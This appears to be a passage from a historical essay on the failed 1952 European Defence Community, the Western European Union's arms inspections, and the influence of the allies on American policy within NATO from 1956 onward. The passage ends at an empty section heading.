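The treaty can be read as a plan for an independent European army. The United States had no seat in the Council and no one in the Commissariat. The six member states would have owned the force, paid for it, trained it and controlled the factories that supplied it. The treaty was to last 50 years, and if NATO ended first, the members would choose a new commander by agreement. The Assembly was also to study a federal or confederal structure for Europe, which could have given the army a government of its own.

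The other reading is that the Community would have recruited and equipped Europeans for the American-led command. Its forces would have been at SACEUR's disposal as soon as they were ready. He could have checked their organisation, equipment and training in peacetime, and would have had his full powers as supreme commander in wartime. The Commissariat would have had to follow his recommendations on where to station troops unless all six governments agreed to set them aside, so a single government that sided with the American general could have blocked the other five. The Commissariat's first tasks would have included arranging for NATO countries to help train the new contingents.

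The second reading is closer to the text on command, which matters most in a war. SACEUR might even have controlled the Community's troops more firmly than those of an ordinary ally, because Community members, unlike other NATO governments, would have had almost no national army in Europe to hold back if they disagreed with him. But he could not have taken the six countries to war by himself, because each government kept the decision to mobilise.

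The case that the Community would have made Europe more independent of the United States looks stronger over a longer period. NATO's European members had separate armies and relied on the Americans to combine them. The Community would have given its six members a common headquarters staff, budget and arms industry, so they would have been better prepared for a later American withdrawal. Robert Schütze, a legal scholar who opposes reviving the treaty, describes the planned force in Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026) as remarkably supranational towards its own members and remarkably dependent on NATO.

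The United States openly supported such an arrangement and gave up little by doing so. CVCE's *The draft EDC Treaty (1952)* lists a draft defence assistance agreement between the United States and the Community from May 1954. American opposition therefore cannot explain the treaty's failure three months later.

### Four ratifications and a vote in Paris

West Germany's lower house approved the treaty on 19 March 1953 by 224 votes to 165, after the constitutional court had upheld it. The lower houses in the Netherlands and Belgium followed that year with much larger majorities, and Luxembourg's single chamber approved it in April 1954 by 47 to 3. Fabbrini attributes Italy's delay in ratifying to a new government that hoped to trade its consent for concessions over Trieste, a port city whose status was still in dispute.

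Successive French governments left the treaty unratified for more than two years. Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, asked the other signatories to change it. He wanted to integrate only the forces stationed in West Germany, so French troops at home would have stayed outside the common force while the whole German contingent joined it. He also wanted to give governments more control over the budget and administration. According to Schütze, the four states that had ratified rejected these changes and made a counterproposal, which failed to win support in the French parliament.

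On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a preliminary motion to postpone discussion of ratification indefinitely. The deputies never voted on the treaty. If 28 of the 319 had changed sides, the motion would have failed, but ratification would still have needed its own majority. Fabbrini calls the vote a "procedural artifice" that in substance rejected the treaty, and the other governments treated it as a rejection.

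### Why the Assembly refused

Much of the opposition came from the Gaullists and the Communists, who had little else in common. The Gaullists, followers of General Charles de Gaulle, did not want to give up the national army, while the Communists opposed an army that would tie France to the United States against the Soviet bloc. Finabel (2026) regards the growing strength of these two groups in the Assembly as decisive. It also argues that Britain's lack of interest fed a French fear of being locked into an organisation that Germany would dominate.

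Britain did sign a mutual defence treaty with the six in 1952 and a cooperation agreement with the Community in April 1954. But a promise to help in a war did not put a British minister in the Council to balance the German one, and many French deputies wanted that balance.

Fear of Germany clearly mattered, and the change from battalions to divisions had made the treaty less able to address it. But that fear cannot be the whole explanation, because within two months of rejecting the treaty France signed the agreements that replaced it, which brought West Germany into NATO with a national army. If German soldiers had been the decisive objection, these agreements should have been harder to accept than the Community. Under them, however, France kept its own army and Britain took on a larger role. The comparison is imperfect, because France was more isolated by October and could hardly refuse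 twice, but it still points to sovereignty and Britain's absence as the stronger causes.

Stalin's death in March 1953 and the Korean armistice that July made a Soviet attack seem less likely. But three of the four ratifying countries completed their votes after both events, so the weaker Soviet threat was not enough by itself to defeat the treaty. It probably reduced support more in France, where the treaty's supporters had always presented German rearmament as a necessity.

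France had been fighting in Indochina since 1946, and its garrison at Dien Bien Phu surrendered in May 1954. The treaty let France keep forces for its overseas territories, but only if these did not compromise its share of the European army. To take troops back from that army for a colonial emergency, France would have needed the agreement of SACEUR, an American general, and a deputy could reasonably object to that. The July ceasefire complicates this argument, since it would have freed troops for Europe and made it easier to match the Germans. Even so, the defeat may have made deputies less willing to give up their national army as well.

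American pressure did not save the treaty. In December 1953 John Foster Dulles, by then secretary of state, warned the allies that failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. The threat was hard to believe because a withdrawal from Europe would have hurt the United States too. The Assembly voted the treaty down eight months later. American backing may even have lost the treaty some votes. Schütze cites the historian Wilfried Loth's view that dependence on NATO was partly why France rejected it.

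France's rejection of the Community denied the dominant state something it cared about. But the United States did not need the Community to get what it had first asked for in 1950, which was German divisions in NATO. West Germany joined the alliance in 1955, after France had delayed German rearmament for several years and affected its terms.

### The proposal to revive the treaty

Seventy years later, Fabbrini argued that two more ratifications would create the Community. He said that under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has ratified a treaty stays committed until it withdraws, and that Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg never withdrew. Italy's parliament never voted on ratification. France's Assembly passed only a procedural motion, and that Assembly belonged to the Fourth Republic, which a new constitution replaced in 1958. Fabbrini contrasted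 the two missing ratifications with the 27 needed to amend the European Union's treaties.

He argues that a long delay is no obstacle, citing the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress proposed in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992. The analogy is weak because the United States adopted no other amendment on congressional pay in between, whereas the six signatories made new defence arrangements within months of the French vote.

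Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues (2025) developed the proposal as policy in *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration*. Sylvie Goulard, a former French defence minister, led the group with Fabbrini. Italian legislators have since taken it up. In February 2025, Enrico Borghi, the former prime minister Matteo Renzi and five other senators introduced a ratification bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Ratifica ed esecuzione del Trattato che istituisce la Comunità europea di difesa* (2025). Mauro Del Barba introduced one in the lower house that April. In June 2026, *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by Fabbrini and two colleagues, described both bills as tabled and reported no vote on either.

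Schütze's main legal objection rests on Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, under which a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and intend the later one to govern. In his view, the Western European Union, which the 1954 agreements created, replaced the Community in this way. Fabbrini (2026), in *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived*, written with the jurist Franz Mayer, replies that the signatories never declared the treaty abandoned, whereas EU leaders did declare the failed European Constitution abandoned in 2007. Fabbrini and his colleagues add that the Western European Union merely revised the Brussels Treaty of 1948 and left military matters to NATO.

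The missing declaration supports Fabbrini, but Schütze can point to the governments' conduct. According to the Italian senators' own bill, Italy withdrew its earlier ratification bill in June 1955 because of the French vote, so the government of the time evidently thought there was nothing left to ratify. Schütze's objection that a 50-year treaty from the 1950s would have expired by 2004 is less persuasive, because the 50 years were to run from the treaty's entry into force, which never happened.

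Scholars also disagree about whether the 1952 treaty is compatible with present-day law. In Verfassungsblog's *Again, the European Defence Community Is Dead, Let It Rest in Peace* (2026), Schütze argues that it conflicts with EU defence procurement rules and with the EU treaties, which assume that members have the national armies it would largely abolish. His opponents reply that the EU leaves defence to its members, who may pool their forces. German law is a separate problem because Germany repealed the constitutional amendment that had allowed it to join in 1968, and its constitutional court now treats military sovereignty as a fundamental part of statehood. Fabbrini's side answers that domestic law does not cancel an international commitment. Even if that is right, a German government would struggle to hand over its army against its own constitution.

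The political obstacles are larger. Il Sole 24 Ore's *That boost needed by the European Defence Community* points to France's political instability before its 2027 presidential election and to Germany's €900 billion national rearmament plan. Mayer himself, in *Can the revival of the EDC spur defense integration in Europe*, sees "important reasons" against revival. The first is that the treaty was originally meant to make war between former enemies impossible or at least difficult.

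Fabbrini and his colleagues concede that command by SACEUR remains a problem in France. They propose appointing a French general as SACEUR, which the North Atlantic Treaty would allow. That would remove the French objection to an American commander, but the United States would have to agree for as long as it remained in the alliance.

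## The Western European Union, 1954–2011

After the French vote against the European army, its six intended members met Britain, the United States and Canada in London from 28 September to 3 October 1954 to agree on a replacement. Ministers signed the resulting agreements in Paris on 23 October. The agreements added West Germany and Italy to the five-country Brussels Treaty of 1948 instead of creating a new body, and the enlarged group took the name Western European Union (WEU).

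West Germany also joined NATO. In NATO's *Protocol on the Accession of the Federal Republic of Germany* (1954), the existing allies noted its promise to do nothing inconsistent with the alliance's defensive character. The revised Brussels Treaty could take effect only after all seven members had ratified it and West Germany had deposited its accession to NATO with the American government, so the Germans accepted limits on their weapons only along with NATO membership. The Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954) lists France, West Germany and Britain as depositing their ratifications on 5 May 1955, and the treaty came into force the next day.

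### A firm promise and no headquarters

The British government published the protocols in full as *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1955). They kept the treaty's 1948 defence clause, which promised an attacked member more certain aid than NATO's Article 5 did. The clause did not cover attacks outside Europe, a limit that mattered to members with colonies.

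A new Article IV left the members with no means of their own to organise that aid. To avoid duplicating NATO's military staffs, the WEU's Council would rely on NATO's military authorities for information and advice. This in effect ruled out rebuilding the headquarters that the Brussels Treaty countries had given up in 1951.

NATO also helped administer the limits on members' forces. The treaty capped the land and air forces that each member could place under SACEUR on the mainland in peacetime. For most members, the ceilings came from the failed army treaty, and West Germany's were 12 divisions and about 1,350 aircraft. A member could exceed its ceiling only if all seven agreed, either in the WEU Council or in NATO. SACEUR's staff inspected the forces under his command, and an officer he chose passed the results to the Council.

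Britain gave France the commitment that the European army had lacked by promising to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the mainland. It also promised not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of members, who were to take SACEUR's views into account. An acute overseas emergency would release Britain from the promise, and it could ask the North Atlantic Council to review the financial terms if the cost strained its external finances. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a history from a Luxembourg research centre, recounts that Britain decided in 1957 to pull back forces and rely more on its nuclear weapons. France had been concerned about the number of German soldiers, but now worried that Britain would keep too few troops on the mainland.

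### The Agency for the Control of Armaments

The treaty also created an inspectorate, the Agency for the Control of Armaments, based in Paris. It had to count all seven members' heavy weapons on the European mainland and make sure that West Germany was not producing the weapons it had renounced.

In London, Chancellor Adenauer had promised that West Germany would not manufacture atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. His promise also covered long-range and guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons, submarines over 350 tons, and naval mines that go off when a ship passes nearby. The Council could relax the limits on missiles, bombers, ships and mines by a two-thirds vote, but only if West Germany asked and the responsible NATO supreme commander recommended it. SACEUR and NATO's supreme commander for the Atlantic were both American officers, so the United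 States had a say in lifting these limits although it did not belong to the WEU. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons had no such procedure.

For every member, the Agency was to count tanks, guns over 90 millimetres, guided missiles, submarines, larger warships and most combat aircraft. How tightly this restrained a government depended on the kind of force:

| Forces or weapons on the mainland | Who set the permitted level | Who inspected |
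|---|---|---|
| Forces under NATO command | NATO's annual review | NATO, at times jointly with the Agency |
| Other national forces | The member's own declaration | The Agency |
| Police and internal defence forces | The member's declaration, within limits agreed in the WEU | The Agency |
| Atomic weapons of members that had not renounced them | The WEU Council, by majority | Nobody, in practice |

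For national forces outside NATO, the Agency had to accept whatever arms total the government declared, provided that it matched the size and mission of those forces. Inspectors could find errors in a government's count of its tanks, for example, but they had little basis for objecting to how many it had.

The rules on violations were stricter. The Agency had to report a violation to the Council at once, and the Council decided by majority how to respond, so an accused member could vote on the response but not veto it. Baruch had failed to win Soviet agreement to this principle in 1946. The WEU's members may have found it easier to accept because they were allies and because, unlike Baruch, they left penalties to be decided later.

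### How the inspections worked

An October 1954 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised press archive, predicted "snap checks" on arms factories and depots. The treaty did call for tests at irregular intervals and free access on demand, but in practice the national authorities always knew that inspectors were coming.

The Agency described its methods in *Le contrôle des armements dans le cadre de l'Union de l'Europe occidentale* (1971). Each year the members answered questionnaires about their weapons, production, trade and defence budgets. The staff compared the answers with documents from NATO's annual review, American and Canadian figures on military aid, and the specialist press. Teams of three experts then visited depots, factories and units. One expert had to speak the local language and was usually a national of the inspected country. The teams checked the depot's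 books against the government's declaration, then counted the weapons, or a sample if the stock was large. Where a ban applied, they looked for signs of forbidden production.

The Agency had about 50 staff, about 20 of them weapons experts. Over fifteen years it carried out around 850 inspections, or slightly more than one a week.

Inspecting private arms factories posed a legal problem. In December 1957 the members signed a convention to protect firms against damage from inspections and to let an international tribunal rule if a firm refused entry, but every member had to ratify it. In March 1963 the British government told Parliament that France and Italy had still not done so (Hansard, 1963). In its 1971 account, the Agency still treated the convention as awaiting ratifications. France had wanted the inspectorate more than anyone, but its delay helped deny inspectors secure legal powers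 in private plants.

The inspectors depended heavily on goodwill. In a report on visits to French factories in spring 1958, summarized by CVCE from the archive papers, they wrote that relations had been most friendly, but only because the Agency had accepted the limits the French authorities imposed. In 1975 a team visited the French aerospace company SNIAS with less than 24 hours' warning. The official in charge recommended longer notice in future because the company had not had time to prepare its production figures. Inspections conducted this way could confirm an honest declaration but were poorly suited to catching a government that meant to cheat.

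The inspections uncovered some omissions. In 1970 the Agency found that France had not declared some Mirage V aircraft, including ones built for Israel that it was withholding under its own arms embargo. The head of the division concerned suggested informally inviting the French to supply the missing figures.

### French nuclear weapons

The treaty's drafters had foreseen a French bomb. Once a member that had kept the right to make atomic weapons began effective production on the European mainland, the Council was to decide by majority vote how many it could hold there. France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, but the Council never set a limit and the Agency never inspected a French warhead.

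French resistance had begun before the test. In April 1959 France opposed recruiting a nuclear expert, although every other delegation thought it justified. Eight years later the Agency still had none. In February 1961 the French ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, told the Council that circumstances had changed since 1954. He said the United States now kept atomic weapons on the European mainland outside the WEU's control, so any ceiling would apply only to France. The British answered that the treaty still gave the Council authority to set stock levels once production was under way.

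France had a point about unequal treatment, because the rule's geographic limits exempted the weapons that Britain kept at home and the United States was not a member. But France had accepted the rule in 1954, when both facts were already known. The complaint also looks partly tactical. In a diplomatic letter of October 1962, Chauvel's successor, Geoffroy Chodron de Courcel, reported that the other members were growing reluctant to accept the French position, and he proposed a new argument that stressed discrimination. In a 2014 interview, Francis Gutmann, a former head of the French foreign ministry's staff, gave the simpler reason that France regarded deterrence as its own affair.

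The other members could have outvoted France, but they did not try to enforce the rule. In the House of Commons in March 1963, the Labour MP William Warbey reminded the minister Edward Heath that he had earlier explained that the Council could not act on French stocks because France had sent no reports. Heath replied that the Agency considered the governments' statements for 1962 satisfactory (Hansard, 1963). A member could thus avoid a majority decision by withholding the information needed to make it.

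France later refused to allow inspection of launchers as well as warheads. In 1975 it would not let inspectors see the Pluton, a short-range nuclear missile. By 1979 the Agency was complaining that France, against the Council's position, had closed a unit with nuclear delivery systems to inspection, while other members regularly opened similar units.

Britain had its own exemptions. Its home territory was outside the Agency's area, and it argued that its weapons depots in mainland Europe were NATO facilities, which only NATO could inspect.

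The nuclear controls on West Germany were weaker than its renunciation suggests. The Agency acknowledged in a 1975 note that there were no checks on whether atomic weapons were being produced on the mainland. The ban also covered only manufacture on German territory, and France itself took advantage of this. In 1957 the French and German defence ministers signed a secret agreement on arms cooperation that included atomic work, and on 25 November Italy joined them in a further agreement. The French prime minister met his British counterpart that day but did not mention it, and the WEU heard of it only afterwards. De Gaulle ended the nuclear part of the cooperation when he returned to power in 1958.

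CVCE nevertheless credits the Agency with restoring trust between France and Germany, and notes that most disputes within it came from Franco-British rivalry. That is plausible, but the Agency's share of the credit is hard to measure. West Germany took until the end of 1963 to form its 12 divisions, and they served under SACEUR, who could see for himself what they had. NATO's command, as well as the inspectors, therefore protected France against a German surprise.

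### Revival and borrowed forces

For most of the Cold War the WEU did little besides inspect weapons and host discussions. Several governments wanted the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to discuss security, but Denmark, Greece and Ireland objected. The other seven Community members were also the seven members of the WEU, and in Rome in October 1984 they agreed to revive it and use it instead. That year they also lifted the remaining limits on German conventional weapons and began to wind down the conventional inspections.

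The first test came in the Persian Gulf in 1987, when mines threatened shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. The Gulf was outside NATO's treaty area, but the revised Brussels Treaty let any member convene the Council over a threat to peace "in whatever area this threat should arise". Britain, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands sent ships to the region. West Germany believed its constitution barred it from sending any, so it moved vessels to the Mediterranean to cover for those that had left. The WEU coordinated the effort but did not command it. In this case the Europeans had the equipment they needed, including more modern minehunters than the US Navy, which had neglected such ships.

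In June 1992, at Petersberg near Bonn, the members listed the missions they were willing to undertake together: humanitarian and rescue work, peacekeeping, and the use of combat troops in crises, including for peacemaking. They planned to draw on national forces for these missions and did not create a separate army.

On 10 July 1992 the WEU's ministers decided to monitor the United Nations embargo on the former Yugoslavia at sea (Bruxelles2, *When the EU(O) conducted a joint maritime embargo with NATO*, 2011). NATO began its own patrols in the Adriatic at the same time. The two operations had many of the same members, so in June 1993 the organisations merged them as Operation Sharp Guard. Both councils supervised it, but NATO's naval commander in Naples, an Italian admiral, ran it. In November 1994 the United States stopped enforcing the arms embargo against Bosnia, but the other navies continued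 to enforce it. The Europeans could therefore continue an operation after the United States had withdrawn from part of it, although they still relied on NATO's chain of command.

In June 1996 NATO ministers in Berlin turned this kind of borrowing into a general arrangement. The WEU could use NATO headquarters and equipment to run an operation that the United States did not want to join, and European officers inside NATO would prepare to command it. The WEU therefore did not have to pay for a separate military structure. But the North Atlantic Council had to approve each loan by consensus, so the United States could veto it. The WEU never carried out a military operation under the arrangement.

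The WEU had an opportunity to act less than a year later, in Albania. Early in 1997, fraudulent investment schemes collapsed there, causing public order to break down, and refugees crossed to Italy. The crisis was close, fairly small and well within the tasks agreed at Petersberg. Italy wanted European action, but Britain and Germany opposed a WEU military operation, which needed unanimity in the WEU Council. Italy then led about 7,000 troops from a group of willing countries, with authorisation from the UN Security Council, while the WEU sent police advisers.

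### Saint-Malo and closure

At Saint-Malo in December 1998, British Prime Minister Tony Blair and French President Jacques Chirac declared that the EU should be able to act militarily on its own, backed by credible forces. British governments had resisted this for decades. The crisis in Kosovo, where Europeans again depended on American power, helped change Blair's mind.

The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, answered with conditions known as the "three Ds". Europe should not duplicate what NATO already did, decouple itself from the United States, or discriminate against NATO members outside the EU, such as Turkey. Mengelberg (2021), in *Permanent change?*, describes these conditions as an attempt to prevent competition between NATO and the EU, which the Netherlands and other Atlantic-minded states especially feared.

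The WEU soon lost its purpose. The Treaty of Amsterdam moved the Petersberg tasks to the EU in 1999, and that June EU leaders meeting in Cologne decided that the EU would take over the WEU's role. Javier Solana, the EU's new foreign policy chief, also became the WEU's secretary-general in November. The WEU's research institute and satellite centre became EU bodies in January 2002.

The mutual-defence promise lasted longest, because the EU had nothing to replace it until the Treaty of Lisbon took effect in December 2009. Lisbon obliges EU members to aid an attacked member by all means in their power, but it also recognises NATO as the foundation of collective defence for those that belong to it. In March 2010 the WEU's ten members, which by then included Spain, Portugal and Greece, announced that they would end the WEU treaty. The organisation, which had 65 staff and an annual budget of €13.4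 million, closed on 30 June 2011.

### Why the WEU depended on NATO

Missing capabilities are the simplest explanation, but the Gulf and Albania count against them as a full one. For a large war the Europeans needed American satellites, transport aircraft and headquarters, and the Berlin arrangement makes sense only if they lacked some of these. In the Gulf and Albania, however, the members had the forces but could not agree to use them through the WEU. They had minehunters in 1987, and in 1997 Italy and its partners managed the Albanian operation without the WEU or American troops.

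American objections to duplication also mattered, though they are easy to overrate. Albright set out her conditions 44 years after the Europeans had agreed by treaty not to duplicate NATO's staffs. The United States took part in the London conference of 1954, so that commitment may reflect its wishes too. But the Europeans had good reasons to want it. A second headquarters would have been expensive, and building one might have encouraged the Americans to leave.

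British and Dutch preference for NATO explains more of the WEU's weakness. In November 1981, well before the revival, British Foreign Office officials recommended fewer arms inspections and proposed cutting the cost of the WEU's ministerial bodies by about 15 percent, according to a note in CVCE's archive summaries. France and Italy blocked the savings. The officials wanted to keep Britain's political support for the WEU and its promise of troops, but had little interest in a more active organisation. The quick change after Saint-Malo also supports this explanation. Europe's military shortages were much the same in June 1999 as they had been during the Albanian crisis, and the United States was still warning against duplication. But Britain had changed its position, and EU leaders took up a task that the WEU had struggled with for years.

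These explanations overlap. Governments that expect to fight through NATO have little reason to buy a second set of headquarters and satellites, and without their own they continue to need NATO. Britain's change of policy did not remove that need. In 2002 the EU negotiated its own version of the Berlin arrangement, known as Berlin Plus, but for the largest operations it still had to ask for equipment and headquarters that any NATO ally, including the United States, could refuse to lend.

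## Allied influence on American policy in NATO, 1956–1987

The western European allies had no joint headquarters outside NATO and depended heavily on American decisions for their safety. Scholars disagree about how often the allies changed those decisions. In *Cooperation among Democracies* (1995), Thomas Risse-Kappen argues that western Europe and Canada influenced American foreign policy during the Cold War more than most analysts assume. In his view, democracies bring their domestic habits of compromise and consultation to their dealings with one another. American officials therefore felt some obligation to listen, and allied officials could work with Americans who already agreed with them.

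Two historians give more weight to power and bargaining. In *NATO's Crisis Years*, Sayle (2014) argues that the allies stayed in NATO because they needed protection and because each hoped to persuade the others to change NATO to suit it. He denies that NATO was kept together by an "Atlantic mystique", the belief that the allies cooperated in a special way because of shared values. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), sees German power as the central problem and argues that by 1963 the main governments had settled it through an arrangement in which West Germany had no nuclear weapons and American troops stayed in Europe.

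An allied success counts as influence only if the United States originally wanted something else, and it supports Risse-Kappen over the historians only if the allies had little to bargain with.

### Suez and the promise to consult

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company on 26 July 1956. President Eisenhower wanted a negotiated settlement that guaranteed passage through the canal, and he opposed using force. Britain and France secretly planned an attack with Israel and misled Washington about it. Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula on 29 October, and Britain and France attacked two days later.

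*Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* (Boughton, 2001) explains how the United States used financial pressure to stop the invasion of Egypt. Britain held the pound at $2.80 and tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserves, because a lower figure would suggest to markets that it might devalue. The war sped up the loss of reserves, and Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, needed a large IMF credit that he could not get without American support. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, but the United Nations had also called for withdrawal, and the US Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, still refused to help until Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

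On 3 December, Britain promised to withdraw its troops, and Humphrey abruptly proposed that it draw $561 million from the IMF at once, with another $739 million on call. A few days earlier he had warned that anything above $561 million would be a problem. On 4 December, Macmillan had to announce that Britain's reserves had fallen below the floor.

In the 1956 Suez crisis, the United States got what it wanted from Britain. NATO's consensus rule did not protect Britain because the pressure came through the IMF and the US Treasury. A veto in one institution is of limited use to an ally when the dominant state can apply pressure through another.

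Risse-Kappen accepts that American power decided the outcome of the Suez crisis, but asks why Eisenhower used it against his closest allies. The United States could have condemned them at the United Nations and done nothing more. Risse-Kappen argues that the allies' deception broke the basic rules of the alliance, so American officials no longer felt bound by those rules either. Relations with Britain recovered quickly. By 7 November Eisenhower was calling the affair a "family spat", and in 1958 Congress allowed the government to share nuclear information with Britain.

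The timing also weakens this explanation. Humphrey withheld the money for almost four weeks after Eisenhower's remark and released it on the day Britain gave way. Anger at being deceived may explain why the pressure began, but keeping it up until Britain gave way looks like bargaining. Shared norms may even have hurt the British, whose leaders convinced themselves that the United States would back an ally in the end.

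Unity among the weaker allies did not help them either. Bures (1997), in *Cooperation within NATO*, tests British and French influence in three disputes, including Suez, and finds that coalitions with American officials were more important than unity among the allies. Britain and France were united in attacking Egypt, but they had little support inside the Eisenhower administration once the attack began.

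The crisis gave new urgency to a report on consultation that the North Atlantic Council had requested in May 1956, before the canal dispute. The "Three Wise Men", foreign ministers Lester Pearson of Canada, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Halvard Lange of Norway, wrote the report. They asked governments to discuss problems "before national positions become fixed". They said a government should not adopt a firm policy on a matter that significantly affects the alliance without consulting, unless consultation is plainly impossible. A government that departs from a consensus should explain why to the Council. The ministers placed a large share of this responsibility on the more powerful members.

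The report left the final decision with each government. UK Parliament's *Council Meeting* records that the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, stressed this to the House of Commons in December and added that emergencies might make consultation impossible. According to NATO's own history, the report "had little immediate impact", although many of its ideas later became standard practice. When the United States and Britain told their allies in 1958 that they intended to intervene in Lebanon and Jordan, the allies had a chance to comment, but several expressed no opinion, according to *Non-Military Cooperation*, a later assessment of the report.

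The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was a harder test of allied influence. President Kennedy's advisers spent the first week deciding, without consulting the allies, how to respond to the Soviet missiles, although Soviet retaliation might have fallen on Europe. In the second week, Kennedy spoke to Macmillan, by then prime minister, almost every day. Macmillan urged Kennedy, who was already inclined to negotiate, to look for a deal and advised him against invading Cuba. Risse-Kappen treats this as evidence of allied influence, but says it is unclear whether the British proposals made a crucial difference.

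His stronger evidence is that Kennedy constantly worried about West Berlin, which Soviet forces could easily seize in retaliation for an attack on Cuba, and that this gave him a reason to choose a naval blockade over an air strike. But a leader can care about an ally's safety without giving that ally a say. Kennedy ended the crisis partly by secretly promising Moscow to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Turkish diplomats had indicated that they might accept removal after a suitable delay, but Turkey was not a party to the deal.

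### Sharing nuclear weapons without sharing the decision to launch

In the 1950s the United States told its allies little about the nuclear weapons in NATO's war plans. Allied forces were preparing to fire American nuclear weapons without knowing how many the United States had or how it meant to use them. Sayle's article *A nuclear education* describes how American officials gradually concluded that this ignorance was causing some of the alliance's main tensions.

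Allied pressure cannot explain every change in American policy, because American preferences also changed from one president to the next. Trachtenberg argues that Eisenhower wanted Europeans to take over much of their own defence and was willing to let them have nuclear weapons for that purpose. The Kennedy administration wanted tighter American control.

In April 1962 NATO's secretary general, Dirk Stikker, gave the Council a report on defence policy whose main themes included the control and sharing of nuclear forces, according to NATO's anniversary history of its nuclear planning. The next month ministers meeting in Athens approved guidelines on nuclear use. The United States promised to consult its allies before using nuclear weapons if time and circumstances allowed. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, also gave the ministers an unusually full account of American nuclear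 strategy. Allies could object during a consultation but could not prevent a launch.

At the same meeting, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, offered sea-based missiles for a jointly owned force. The proposal became the Multilateral Force. Its best-known version would have put 200 Polaris missiles on 25 surface ships with crews of mixed nationality. American supporters hoped to satisfy West Germany without giving it a national bomb. The allies would have shared the cost, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles.

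West Germany was the ally most interested in the Multilateral Force. France was hostile, and Britain was reluctant and proposed an alternative. In December 1964 President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies to accept the plan, and it lapsed over the next two years. Allied resistance helped defeat an American proposal, but the Soviet Union also opposed the force, and Johnson doubted that Congress would approve it. West Germany, the ally the force was meant to satisfy, did not get it. Norms of consultation among democracies are little help in explaining which ally should prevail when the allies disagree. Fear of Germany, which Sayle emphasizes, explains more. According to a NATO (2019) review of his later book, some allies worried that West Germany might seek nuclear weapons, and at other times that it might come to terms with Moscow.

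McNamara's alternative was a committee, and in September 1966 the defence ministers of five countries were due to meet in Rome to discuss making it permanent. Beforehand, Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, sent the secretary of state a paper on whether the idea could "satisfy European nuclear aspirations" (Hughes, in *The Special Committee*). His question is evidence that American officials were designing the committee around what the Europeans might accept.

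The ministers approved a permanent Nuclear Planning Group that December. Seven countries attended the group's first meeting in April 1967. According to the communiqué (NATO 1967), McNamara led a discussion of strategic forces and missile defence, and the ministers agreed that the alliance's existing strategic forces were large enough. The communiqué reads more like an account of an American briefing than of a negotiation.

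The Europeans soon took on a larger role. In a memorandum, William Rogers, President Nixon's secretary of state, discussed differences between European and American views on battlefield nuclear weapons and reported on a European effort to draft guidelines for their use. British and German officials did much of the drafting, and NATO adopted provisional guidelines in 1969. This drafting is better evidence of influence than the 1967 communiqué, because the Europeans were writing rules for weapons that belonged mostly to the United States.

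Several allies also had aircraft and missile units that would have carried American warheads in a war, once the American president released them. No ally gained authority to launch American weapons, though Britain and France could launch their own. An ally could refuse to let its forces carry out a strike, but it could not stop the United States from using American aircraft, submarines or missiles instead.

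The United States kept custody of the warheads in peacetime, which helped reconcile NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements with the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Alberque (2017) argues that the treaty's final wording met the concerns of NATO, the superpowers, the Soviet bloc and the non-aligned countries. The allies had given up the Multilateral Force, but they kept a role in nuclear war plans, a role the treaty might otherwise have ended.

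### France leaves the command

After his return to power, de Gaulle first tried to change NATO from within by proposing that the United States, Britain and France run it together. The United States would not accept this, and France began withdrawing forces from NATO's command. In March 1966 de Gaulle told Johnson that France would leave the integrated command altogether and that foreign forces and headquarters had to leave French territory. The United States wanted France to stay, but it complied with his demands. SACEUR's headquarters moved to Belgium the following spring.

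De Gaulle's actions suggest he was still cautious about doing without American protection, although the NATO review of Sayle's book says he no longer thought France needed it. France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, so Article 5 still covered it. It kept its seat on the Council and kept troops in West Germany, and in 1967 French and NATO commanders agreed on how they might cooperate in a war.

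Geography allowed France to leave NATO's integrated command without losing American protection. American forces in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, so the United States could not easily stop protecting France while still defending West Germany. Johnson chose not to punish France, partly because a public quarrel could have damaged the rest of the alliance. The French case therefore shows that a member can leave a command without losing much when the leader cannot withdraw protection from that member alone. An exposed state such as West Germany could not have counted on keeping its protection if it had left.

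France lost some influence. Its officers gave up their posts in the integrated command, and its ministers stopped taking part in the Defence Planning Committee, where the other fourteen allies now made most decisions about their common forces. According to NATO's account of the Nuclear Planning Group, this committee founded the group in December 1966, so France had no part in the decision. In 2003, the allies also used the committee to get around French objections to helping Türkiye.

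De Gaulle's withdrawal from NATO's integrated military command gave French forces more freedom, but it also removed the veto that had most constrained American strategy. Since the early 1960s the United States had wanted NATO to adopt "flexible response", preparing to answer a Soviet attack at several levels of force instead of relying on early, massive nuclear retaliation. France had blocked the change. After the withdrawal, the other allies adopted it in 1967, in a compromise version that kept the threat of nuclear escalation the Europeans valued.

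Other allies also gained from his departure. West Germany played a more confident part in NATO, according to the review. In December 1967 the alliance adopted a report by the Belgian foreign minister, Pierre Harmel, that made better relations with the Soviet Union one of NATO's tasks alongside defence. The United States had reason to listen to its allies, since it could not risk another withdrawal like France's. But it also supported Harmel's study, so the report is only modest evidence that the allies changed its mind.

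### The missiles of 1979 and the treaty of 1987

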